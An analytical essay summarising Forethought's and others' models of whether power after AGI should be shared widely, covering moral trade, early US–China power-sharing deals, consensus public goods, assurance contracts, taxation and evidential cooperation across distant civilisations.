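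Assuming that only relative budgets matter, a lone bodhisattva with a tiny share would get every distant galaxy if nobody else wanted them. This assumption is generous, because easygoers who owned those galaxies and knew how much she wanted them might hold out for more than she could offer.

The effect of relaxing the assumption of linear value depends on how fast value diminishes. Suppose value is the square root of the share that bodhisattvas control, bodhisattvas are 1 in 10,000 and rivals are 1 in 10. Sharing power among everyone is then worth about 0.03, or roughly 300 times as much as a random ruler, compared with ten times as much when value is linear. This supports Forethought's view that diminishing value strengthens the case for diversity.

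But if the value of extra resources diminishes so fast that a common-sense utopia in one galaxy scores 0.8, easygoers can achieve most of the possible value without any bodhisattvas. When the two rarer types are each 1 in 10,000, a random ruler is almost certain to be an easygoer and would probably do well too. The model would then give little reason to prefer a large group, and the case for one would have to rest on the danger posed by the kind of people who seize power.

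### Champions of rare values

People with rare values can also do good by changing what others want. Forethought calls such people *champions*. For example, perhaps most people's values focus on conscious experience, but they would pursue a completely different kind of moral good if a champion drew their attention to it.

Philosophers have made similar arguments about ordinary societies. In an outline of *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor*, Nguyen and Bailey (2025) suggest that a society is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome if it has both moral warriors for justice and kind, empathetic people. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post about a draft by the same two philosophers, adds that most unusual moral visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, like that of the first abolitionists.

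Abolition also shows the limits of the argument for giving champions power. The first abolitionists persuaded people without ruling anyone, which suggests that a good idea can spread before its champions hold power. However, Forethought notes that many countries gave up slavery and the slave trade under pressure from Britain, so the idea's success owed much to the power of a state that had adopted it.

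Champions could help most where the bodhisattva model predicts the lowest expected value. Suppose again that bodhisattvas are 1 in 10,000 and rivals 1 in 10. If champions persuaded a tenth of the rivals to become bodhisattvas, a large group's expected value would rise from 0.001 to about 0.10, an increase that no auction could achieve.

Persuasion on this scale depends on what motivates the listeners. Forethought distinguishes people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from people who want a particular thing that they happen to think is best. Someone of the second kind who fights poverty would keep fighting it even if a champion convinced her that something else mattered more.

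A group may also not need thousands of champions if it contains even one *superreflector*, someone who has AI systems search known and newly invented value systems for the insights that champions would have contributed. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a single ruler has about a 1 percent chance of being a superreflector. The chance that a group contains at least one is 42 percent for 100 people and 97 percent for 10,000. The limit of about 10,000 holders comes from these figures.

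Superreflectors may be common, since Forethought expects that everyone will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But a search by AI might miss what a person learns by living according to a value. Torges's *How long is the long reflection?*, another Forethought essay from November 2026, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If some moral insights come only from becoming a different sort of person, a superreflector's AI might describe a way of life accurately and still fail to convey why anyone would want it. Living champions would then be hard to replace, and 10,000 holders would be too few for the rarest insights. If one person in a million had such an insight, a random group of 10,000 would have a 1 percent chance of including one of them, compared with 63 percent for a group of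 a million.

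## Trade between people with different values

The bodhisattvas in Forethought's model get the distant galaxies only because easygoers are willing to sell them. Much of the case for sharing power widely therefore depends on whether people who disagree about what is good can trade, and how much that trade could achieve.

### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its opening example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and Paul agrees to stop eating meat. Paul thinks the extra few hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles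 her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

People who want opposite things can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the two charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. If each instead thinks their own charity is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two donations together as equivalent to $500 for their own charity. Both would still prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own charity.

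A deal has to leave both parties better off than they would be without it, and sometimes no single option does. Ord imagines two people who would achieve far more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. Suppose each values working alone at 4, joint work on their own project at 10, and joint work on the other's project at 3. Neither will agree to help the other, but tossing a coin to choose the joint project has an expected value of 6.5 for each, which is better than working alone. Ord thinks a side payment, such as a donation to a charity the other person chooses, would usually work better than a coin toss. Power holders could use the same methods for things they can't divide, such as the Earth.

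### Trust and a fair starting point

Trade requires people to differ in what they care about most and to trust each other. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat. They could each leave money with a third party and forfeit it if they broke the deal. She also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust* and thinks contract law can't provide it.

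Organised moral trade has a short history. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites such as Nader Trader paired supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states. The Nader supporter would vote for Gore and the Gore supporter for Nader, so that each candidate received the vote where it would help more. Several of these sites closed because their operators feared prosecution, though a federal appeals court later found such swaps legal. In 2012, Repledge.com planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity, but it shut down before making any trades.

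Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and the cost of arranging deals tiny. This would help most with checking that people keep their promises. Some deals may still lack counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. For example, someone who pays an owner to treat digital minds kindly can't be sure that he ever planned to be cruel, whereas someone who buys a galaxy can be fairly sure that the owner wouldn't have given it away.

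Ord points out that a person who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Trade therefore has to start from a situation that nobody has deliberately made worse in order to get paid, since otherwise it becomes extortion.

Even a fair deal is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord thinks trade is unlikely to make the world worse by the correct moral view, because most people's views are probably close to it. This is reassuring if roughly correct views are enough to achieve most of the possible value. But if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, two people with nearly correct views could make a deal that satisfies them both and still misses most of that value.

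### Differences in place, time and risk

Some people care where their resources are. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine environmentalists who keep the Earth and its ecosystems while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. Suppose people with common-sense values own 99 percent of the galaxies, and total utilitarians own the other 1 percent. On the utilitarians' view, value is proportional to resources, so without trade they achieve 1 percent of the possible value. If the others want little beyond the Milky Way and sell the rest, the utilitarians achieve almost all of the possible value, and the others lose almost nothing. The two value systems are *resource-compatible*, meaning both groups can get most of what they want from the same resources.

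People also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year would give up as much as 131 units of resources in a century to get one unit today. Patient people could therefore buy a large part of the distant future from impatient people. This would help if patient people had better values, but Forethought warns that someone can be very patient and completely misguided.

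People can also gain from trade when they have different attitudes to risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units of resources if the world is rich and 10 if it is poor, with equal probability. Annie's values are linear in resources, while Bob's are logarithmic. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the world is rich, and she promises him 8 if it is poor. Annie's expected resources rise from 55 to 66. Bob's fall from 55 to 44, but he considers his new gamble as good as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6 before the deal. On average, insurance like this moves resources to people with linear values, whatever those values are.

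### The twofold limit on mixed goods

Trades based on differences in place, time and risk do little for two people who both want every galaxy, but for different purposes. They might still find a *mixed good* (Forethought calls it a hybrid good), which serves both value systems at once. For example, if one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

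Suppose two power holders with linear values own one galaxy each. Without a deal, each gets 1 unit of value from their own galaxy and nothing from the other's. If they use both galaxies for a mixed good that achieves a fraction h of the ideal by each person's values, each gets 2h, so the deal is worth making only if h is above 0.5. Because h can't exceed 1, the deal can at most double the value each person gets, as Forethought points out.

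With n equal power holders, each multiplies their value by n × h. The table shows this multiplier. If it is 1 or less, the deal isn't worth making.

| How close the mixed good comes to each person's ideal | 2 holders | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

A hundredfold gain for 100 people would require a good that all 100 considered ideal, and Forethought doesn't expect one to exist in most cases. A million people could get the same gain from a good that each valued only 0.01 percent as much as their ideal. But that would be a consensus good rather than a compromise, and people would be tempted to let others pay for it.

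The twofold limit applies to two people with equal shares. More generally, someone who controls a share s of all resources can multiply the value they get by at most 1/s. A group with 1 percent of resources could in principle gain a hundredfold from a mixed good, while the group with the other 99 percent could gain only about 1 percent. The larger group would therefore agree to use everything for the mixed good only if, by its own values, that good was more than 99 percent as valuable as its ideal good.

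Similar values can make a mixed good harder to find. Forethought compares two people who worship different gods with a third who mainly cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so each worshipper would probably gain more from a deal with the environmentalist, even though the two worshippers seem to have more in common. For linear views in general, the best use of resources is likely to be so specific that no compromise does much better than letting each side keep what it has.

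### Partial agreement plus trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think trade is the most likely route to a near-best future. They doubt that most people will come to hold the right values and act on them. But a minority might, and Forethought uses "minority" to include groups as small as about one person in a million, weighted by power. If that minority devoted most of its resources to doing good and could trade with everyone else, the future might be mostly great even if most people never aimed at the good. This possibility is one reason MacAskill no longer puts the expected value of the future below 1 percent, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering.

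How much trade achieves depends on which moral view is correct. If the correct view is easy to satisfy, the minority who hold it need to buy only a few resources, and others lose almost nothing by selling them. If it is linear, meaning that value rises in proportion to resources, the minority has to compete with everyone else who wants unlimited resources.

In 2025, Forethought roughly guessed that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If the same holds for people with the right values, and they are 1 in 10,000 of the population, they would be only 1 in 1,000 of the people bidding for distant galaxies. This is the bodhisattva model's bad case, in which one power holder in ten is a rival and even sharing power among everyone achieves only about 0.001.

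Reflection and wealth could make linear values more common. Optimists hope that rich people will turn to altruism once they have satisfied their other wants. But Forethought estimates that billionaires own around $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is only 6 percent of what they would earn from a 5 percent return. People could also keep spending on themselves, for example by collecting galaxies or building more shrines to their own image.

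Several other things could block this route. Threats could destroy much of what trade creates, and a small group of power holders might include nobody with the right values. Competition might shape the future in ways nobody chose, or early decisions might rule out the best futures before the minority can bargain for them.

The minority also has a reason to bargain early. People who are not yet rich might happily give up their claims on distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they have that life, they may want more galaxies for their own sake and demand far more for their claims. But those who trade early may later feel cheated.

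### When a majority bans what a minority values most

A minority that owns a great deal of space can still lose most of the value of that space if the law forbids the best use of it. Suppose the best possible experiences are 100 times as valuable as any the law allows, but occur only in minds that most people find disturbing. If the majority bans such minds, the minority's galaxies lose 99 percent of their value, and the ban would also apply to any other galaxies the minority bought.

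If most voters feel only mild distaste, trade could in principle remove the ban, because the minority would pay far more to lift it than those voters would ask. But voters need a legal way to accept the offer. Forethought notes that most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, although US law effectively lets voters swap them, and legislators often support each other's bills. Ord gives the example of an independent senator with the deciding vote, who backs several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most. A minority in a world parliament could do the same if others sometimes needed its votes, but not if it faced a permanent majority.

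Majorities could also limit a ban to the places they care about. A ban covering only the Milky Way would spare most people from seeing minds they dislike and leave billions of galaxies open to the minority. This wouldn't satisfy people who object to such minds wherever they exist, and sometimes those people would be right, for example if the minds were suffering.

### Why a single ruler has nobody to trade with

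Trade requires each party to control something that the other wants. A single ruler already controls everything, so nobody on Earth has anything to offer him except perhaps approval. The formula for mixed goods implies the same, since someone whose share is 1 can multiply his value by at most 1. Some of his subjects might have the right values and want only the distant galaxies that he ignores, but they would have to rely on his generosity. An easygoing ruler might give those galaxies away. If he wanted them for something else, even slightly, his subjects couldn't change his mind by offering a trade.

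Forethought describes one unusual exception. A ruler might think his choices are evidence of what similar beings choose in parts of the universe he can never reach. That could give him a reason to favour goods they all value, as if he had made a deal with them.

### Deals that people must make early

Having even two power holders makes some trade possible, which is one reason Forethought would like the United States and China to agree to share power before either knows who would win. Forethought's example is set just before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems begin to improve AI very rapidly. Each country has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Forethought assumes that both countries value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each country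 would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000.

If the United States has a probability p of winning, the resources left over after giving each country just enough to make it accept are

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the United States would win | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
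| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both countries would accept an even split as long as each had at least about an 8 percent chance of winning. The surplus tends to shrink the longer they wait before agreeing. If the odds are even today, but next year both countries will know that one of them has a 90 percent chance of winning, the surplus will fall from 98 to 60 percent, whichever country is ahead. Once one country is certain to win, it has no reason to share.

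This result, like hedging in general, depends on additional resources having diminishing value. If both countries valued resources linearly, a deal at even odds would benefit them only by avoiding the losses from a struggle. Governments probably value a secure share of the future more than an even chance of getting all or nothing, but leaders with unlimited ambitions might not.

People could also trade on unsettled moral questions. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the correct moral theory adds up the value of all lives, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. He promises Ava all of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects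 to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

Ava's gain is again limited to a factor of about two, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a large market, she could trade away everything she would own if the theory were false and multiply her expected impact by about 9. However high the stakes, she could not gain more than a factor of 10, which is one divided by the theory's probability.

Deals like Ava's would give more resources to people acting on whichever theory turned out to be right, which would make the future better even on a linear view. But Ava and Ben need a way to decide whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests that they use an AI model they both trust and agree on the question and date in advance. If the model got the answer wrong, the deal would move resources to the wrong person.

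Enforcement is a problem for all these agreements. A country that becomes sure of winning has a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, give AI systems the power to punish a breach, or build a joint military force under AI control. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something would work, though the AI-based methods would be new and untested when the countries had to rely on them. Private citizens have courts, but in most common-law countries they generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If governments gave everyone shares in the stars, any wealth that people could put up as collateral beforehand might be tiny by comparison.

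### The risk of fixing ignorance in place

Uncertainty makes early deals possible, but it is also the main objection to them, because people would be giving up vast resources before they understood what those resources were worth or what they themselves wanted. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar market in galaxies could permanently turn an equal distribution of power into a highly concentrated one, even without coercion.

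Forethought proposes several safeguards, such as requiring people to pass a test of understanding before they trade, or to keep at least 90 percent of their future claims. A court or a trusted AI could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. The 90 percent rule seems the most reliable of these because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge whether a deal is wise. Cancelling deals is harder to get right, since everyone who loses a bet has a reason to call it a mistake, and insurance is useless if the losing side can always get out of the deal.

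*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) summarised the proposal on a discussion forum. In response, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and leaving wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. He suspected that truly wise deals would look quite different from any in the paper. His approach would lock in less ignorance, but it requires much more trust in whoever interprets the principles.

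The objection is weaker against power-sharing between countries than against private sales. If the United States and China each kept half of all resources, both could later change how they used them, but a citizen who had sold her galaxies could not. In a comment on finm's post, OscarD worried that two rival powers in space might fight or threaten each other. He would prefer them to build one superintelligence that gives weight to both countries' values, partly because compromise within a single agent seems easier than trade between two. That would replace two independent decision-makers with one, so a mistake in designing it could affect everything.

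Michael Dickens replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement that they can do so safely. Such a pause could also preserve the gains from a later deal. Those gains shrink as the countries learn who will win, and they would learn this more slowly if neither was racing ahead.

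## Shared moral goods that only a large group would pay for

When two people want the same galaxies for different purposes, a compromise can at most double what each of them gets. A large group can gain far more if its members all care a little about the same thing and pool resources to provide it.

### Nobles and peasants

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so an extra dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But a noble cares a million times as much about himself as about any one peasant, so he values a dollar given away only a hundredth as much as a dollar kept, and no noble donates anything.

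Now suppose the nobles vote on a tax that takes a dollar from each of them. Each noble still loses one dollar, but the peasants receive a thousand, and he values their gain at ten times his loss. Nobles who would never donate would therefore vote unanimously for the tax. They would support it if they cared about the peasants more than a tenth as much as they do now, but they would donate voluntarily only if they cared more than a hundred times as much.

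Christiano puts the tax at 90 percent. A reader's comment on *Moral public goods* gives the highest rate the nobles would support as one minus the number of peasants per noble divided by how many times richer each noble is than a peasant. Here that is 1 − 1,000/10,000, or 90 percent. At that rate, a noble's gain only just makes up for his loss. His favourite rate is 45 percent, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. This fits Christiano's conclusion that the argument supports redistributing roughly half of income, but not levelling incomes almost completely.

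A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Christiano calls relieving poverty a *moral public good* because the nobles want it for moral reasons, no matter who pays. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty, provided everyone else did.

Another reader doubted that most people really want a world without extreme poverty. If they did, the reader argued, they would press governments to coordinate on foreign aid as they do on pollution or arms control. The reader suggested that donors may mainly want to be seen as good. Governments have an aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, but most rich countries miss it. The objection is fair because the argument works only for people who value the outcome itself and not just their own part in it.

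### A million galaxies

Forethought applies the argument to space with an example in which a million people each own one distant galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulations of himself or with a consensus good, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Every owner values both uses linearly. He values simulations of himself 1,000 times as much as the consensus good and places no value on other people's simulations.

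If everyone creates simulations, each person gets 1 unit of value from his own galaxy. If everyone funds the consensus good instead, there are a million galaxies of it. Each galaxy is worth a thousandth of a unit to each person, so he gets 1,000 units.

Forethought also gives a general condition for the deal to pay. Suppose each person's utility is

u = s + m × g,

where s is what he spends on his own project, g is what everyone together spends on the consensus good, and m is the relative weight he puts on it. If N people agree to switch, each gives up one unit of s for every N units added to g. He gains m × N and loses 1, so the deal is worth making only if N is at least 1/m. With m at 0.001, a group of 999 would spend nothing on the consensus good, and a group of 1,001 able to make binding deals would spend everything on it. A ruler is a group of one, so he would fund it only if he valued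 it at least as much as his own project.

In a large enough group, how altruistic people are hardly affects how much they spend on the consensus good. A million people with m at 0.001 would spend everything on it, as would a million with m at 0.5. Forethought therefore suggests that what people agree on might matter more than how much they care about it.

Nobody has measured m. In April 2026, Forethought guessed that it lies between one-millionth and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, a group of ten has a one in six chance of being large enough for the deal, a group of a thousand has an even chance, and a group of a million is certain to be large enough. This is another reason Forethought's upper figure is about a million power holders. Forethought doubts that m is much smaller than one-millionth, partly because such a faint preference would be hard to distinguish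 from no preference. But two months earlier, it had said it was somewhat plausible that people value their own projects a few billion times as much as consensus goods. If so, a million power holders would be far too few, and the deal might require most of humanity.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's fuller example adds ordinary personal needs. The world has $100 trillion to spend, and each person's utility is

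u = √b + 0.025s + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here b is a person's spending on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, s is his spending on simulations of himself, and g is everyone's total spending on the consensus good. All amounts are in dollars.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
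| 10 billion people with equal shares and coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

These figures come from comparing what one more dollar is worth in each use. A dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on the consensus good adds 5 × 10⁻¹², so a ruler never buys the consensus good. If the ruler has already spent b dollars on basics, another dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√b), which falls to 0.025 when b reaches $400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations.

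With equal shares, each person has $10,000. Without coordination, each faces the same choice as the ruler and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. With coordination, everyone gives the same amount, so each dollar per person raises $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each of them. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on simulations, so nobody buys simulations. It is also more than the value of another dollar of basics beyond the first $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900.

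Each person's utility rises from 260 without coordination to 505 with it. This gain is much smaller than in the million-galaxy example because people value their simulations 5 billion times as much as the consensus good, and there are only 10 billion people. With 4 billion people, even perfect coordination would lead to no spending on the consensus good.

### Other kinds of preference

Most of these results depend on linear values. Forethought also tried functions in which both kinds of spending have diminishing value. One ruler then spends more on the consensus good than an uncoordinated crowd does, but often less than a coordinated crowd.

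Suppose 100 people each have utility √s + 0.1√g, where s is again spending on private projects and g is total spending on the consensus good. An uncoordinated crowd spends 0.01 percent of all resources on the consensus good, a ruler spends 1 percent, and a coordinated crowd spends 50 percent. The ruler spends more than the uncoordinated crowd because one person's private wants run into diminishing returns much sooner than a hundred people's do. So if people can't coordinate, sharing power more widely reduces spending on the consensus good. If they can coordinate, the crowd spends more than the ruler, because each member bears only a hundredth of the good's cost, and here that outweighs the effect of diminishing returns.

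A ruler can devote more to the consensus good than a large group would if people have no private use for resources beyond some threshold. Suppose there are 20 billion galaxies and eight billion people, each of whom wants one galaxy for himself and has no private use for a second. A ruler would keep one galaxy and devote nearly 20 billion to the consensus good, while eight billion people would keep one each and devote the other 12 billion. However, the ruler devotes more only if people care extremely little about the consensus good. If they value a galaxy devoted to it at more than an eight-billionth of their own galaxy, a coordinated group would give up even its private galaxies and devote all 20 billion to it.

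The distribution of power makes no difference if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, regardless of its price. If everyone gives 5 percent of their resources to the consensus good, it receives 5 percent of all resources however power is distributed, whether or not people coordinate.

| What people value | One ruler | Crowd without coordination | Crowd with coordination |
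|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods linearly | 0% | 0% | 100% if N is above 1/m, otherwise 0% |
| Both goods with square roots, as above | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| One private galaxy each, then the consensus good | Nearly 100% | 60% | 60%, or 100% if the consensus weight is above one in eight billion |
| Fixed fractions, with 5% for the consensus good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

People today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to charity, since they rarely donate a much larger share after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. This is the strongest evidence against the argument. But Forethought points out that the utility function behind this behaviour counts only a person's own spending on the good. Someone with this function wants to contribute personally but doesn't value what others contribute, so the consensus good isn't a public good for them.

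Christiano also doubts that fixed weights describe people well. To explain why people give so little to effective charities, the weights would have to be extreme. Either people care about themselves more than 10 million times as much as about a stranger, or they care about themselves less than 1 percent as much as about the rest of the world combined. In the second case, they would become radically more altruistic if they gained great power. He finds neither convincing and thinks donating is more like contributing to a local park.

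Forethought argues that people will be so rich after superintelligence that they will soon satisfy every want with diminishing returns, and would then spend almost everything else on any linear wants they have. This is plausible for people who have linear wants, but most people may not have any.

### Why people might not pay

Even when everyone would gain from a deal, each person would gain slightly more by letting the others contribute without him. If one of the million galaxy owners keeps his galaxy for simulations while everyone else contributes theirs to the consensus good, he gets 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all keep their galaxies, each ends up with 1 unit.

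An *assurance contract* is meant to solve this problem. People promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can benefit by refusing, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But this also means the contract can easily fail in a large group. If each of a million people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of refusing, perhaps by mistake or because the organisers misjudged what that person wanted, the deal has only a 37 percent chance of success.

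A lower threshold makes the contract less brittle but brings back the temptation to let others pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who value the consensus good 1 percent as much as their own projects. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1. Signing is worthwhile only for someone whose signature makes the difference. If exactly 899 others sign, his signature creates $900 of spending that is worth $9 to him, for a net gain of $8. If 900 or more others sign, he loses $1 for nothing. People are indifferent between signing and refusing when

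8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

This happens when each person has about an 89.5 percent chance of signing, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time.

Larger groups have more to gain, which makes success more likely, but the gains must be enormous. With 100 million people who value the consensus good 0.1 percent as much as their own projects, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it only 0.001 percent as much, it would still bring each person $900 of benefit for $1, yet it almost always fails. Solving the same equation gives about a 0.1 percent chance of success. (Forethought prints 0.001 percent, which looks like a probability of 0.001 with a stray percent sign.)

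Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. *Dominant assurance contracts* pay signatories a small sum if the deal fails, but this doesn't discourage people from holding out in the hope that the deal will succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* attracts donors by matching their gifts, so it needs another source of money. Social pressure works in communities of hundreds or thousands, where people know one another, but probably not among billions. Forethought thinks a scheme with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might work, but it has looked at such schemes less closely.

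With advanced technology, someone who expects a deal could avoid paying by altering his own mind so that he no longer cares about the good. The organisers would then leave him out, since he would refuse any offer, and the others would pay for what he used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Organisers could promise to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might alter their minds before the organisers made that promise.

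Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about markets. Like Forethought, they expect AI to make deals much cheaper, and they think people would then bargain their way to efficient outcomes. Cheaper deals would help two people trading galaxies. But the contract among 1,000 signatories usually fails even in a calculation that assumes signing and enforcement cost nothing.

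### The case for taxation

Forethought concludes that taxation is the best available way to fund consensus goods. A voter who supports a tax knows that everyone else will pay it too, and someone who stops caring about the good still has to pay. Consensus goods are therefore most likely to be funded if a very large number of people can vote and one government, or a few, can tax them. Under the linear model, if every person owned a separate galaxy and answered to nobody, no one would spend anything on these goods. Millions of small independent states would spend little more.

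Taxes are a crude way to raise the money. If 60 percent of voters choose to fund one good, the other 40 percent must help pay for it even if they don't care about it, and the goods they prefer may get no funding.

A government also needs a reason to spend taxes on public goods rather than on its friends. Goldstein and Salib find one in *selectorate theory*, which assumes that leaders want to stay in power and must keep a *winning coalition* of supporters happy to do so. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If he depends on 100 supporters, he can give them $10 million each. If he depends on 50 million, he can give them only $20 each, so he would do better to spend the money on a public good that each of them values at $100. Broad power thus gives leaders a reason to provide public goods even if voters aren't altruistic.

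Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive would weaken in the far future. But a leader with loyal AI soldiers and officials might not need a winning coalition. The theory also best fits goods that supporters use themselves, such as roads and schools. Under the theory, leaders have less reason to fund flourishing civilisations in distant galaxies, because supporters would have to want them for moral reasons.

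Taxation may also depend on citizens' moral attitudes. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado 2025) models people who decide whether to hide income from tax authorities partly by imagining that others did the same. In the model, this moral reasoning lets the state collect more tax and leads even a selfish elite to spend more on public goods and keep less for itself. If the model is right, a government can't simply force contributions from people who have no inclination to cooperate.

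### Cooperation with distant civilisations

A sole ruler has no partners on Earth, but he might treat his own choices as evidence of what similar rulers choose in parts of the universe he can never reach. This is the idea behind *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which assumes a vast or infinite universe with enormous numbers of civilisations.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, explains the reasoning with two identical computer programs that can't communicate. Each must decide whether to give something up to help the other. Because the programs are identical, they will make the same choice, so if one helps, the other will too. Causal decision theory usually recommends refusing, since one program's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends helping, because it judges an act by what one should expect to happen given that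 one does it. According to Treutlein, functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory also favour cooperation.

A ruler who accepts this reasoning treats his own choice between funding the consensus good and funding simulations of himself as evidence of how similar rulers elsewhere will choose. He values the consensus good wherever it is funded but doesn't care about other rulers' simulations of themselves, so a dollar spent on the consensus good becomes more valuable to him relative to one spent on simulations of himself. The size of this multiplier depends on the number of similar decision-makers who share his consensus values, divided by the number who share his idiosyncratic ones.

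In the $100 trillion example, a dollar spent on simulations is worth 0.025 to the ruler. If his choice matches those of a trillion others who value the same consensus good, and none of them wants copies of him, a dollar spent on that good is worth 5 to him, or 200 times as much. If choosing the good raises each of the others' chance of choosing it by only 1 percentage point, the dollar is still worth 0.05 to him, twice as much as with simulations. Forethought thinks the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰, but its researchers disagree about the size because similar decision-makers may also tend to share idiosyncratic values.

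This kind of cooperation also removes the temptation to let others pay, since a ruler who refuses to contribute should expect similar rulers to refuse too. With such cooperation, the distribution of power on Earth would matter much less for funding consensus goods.

However, the ruler must first accept a disputed decision theory. *Anthropic decision theory (2011)* argues that causal decision theorists will not cooperate with agents they can't affect, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with causal decision theorists because they won't reciprocate. The ruler must also believe that many distant decision-makers reason as he does, though he can never observe any of them.

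Treutlein finds further difficulties when the distant parties want different things. They have to settle on the same compromise without talking, and some of them may do better by forming a smaller group. Uncertainty also reduces the gains. In one of his models, where returns follow a square root, halving the probability each side assigns to the other's existence cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. Consensus goods avoid some of these problems because everyone funds the same thing, but the ruler would still have to work out which of his values strangers share. A ruler who never accepted the theory would spend as if he were alone, so this kind of cooperation is a weak substitute for sharing power.

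### Whether widely shared goods are good ones

The value of the future depends on what the consensus goods are, as well as on how much people spend on them. A deal to fund these goods is also useful only if people partly agree, because people who all wanted the same things would pay for them without a deal, and people who had nothing in common would have nothing to fund together.

A good that most people value after reflection is probably also good by a subjectivist's own standards, unless she is in the minority. A moral realist can instead hope that if some uses of resources really are best, many people will give them at least a little weight. Coordination could then direct most spending to those uses, even if each person cares about them only slightly.

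But people won't necessarily fund the most widely shared good. People prefer to join a group of S people funding a good with weight v over a larger group of L people funding a good with weight w whenever S × v > L × w. A billion nationalists might therefore fund something for their own nation instead of a good that all humanity values. Even a good that all humans value may be far from the best one, for example if they favour minds like their own over others that could flourish more.

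A broader coalition might choose better goods to fund. If it included aliens with very different bodies and histories, the goods that all members valued would be less likely to reflect human peculiarities. But civilisations that last long enough to cooperate may mostly share a desire for survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose and may have no value in themselves.

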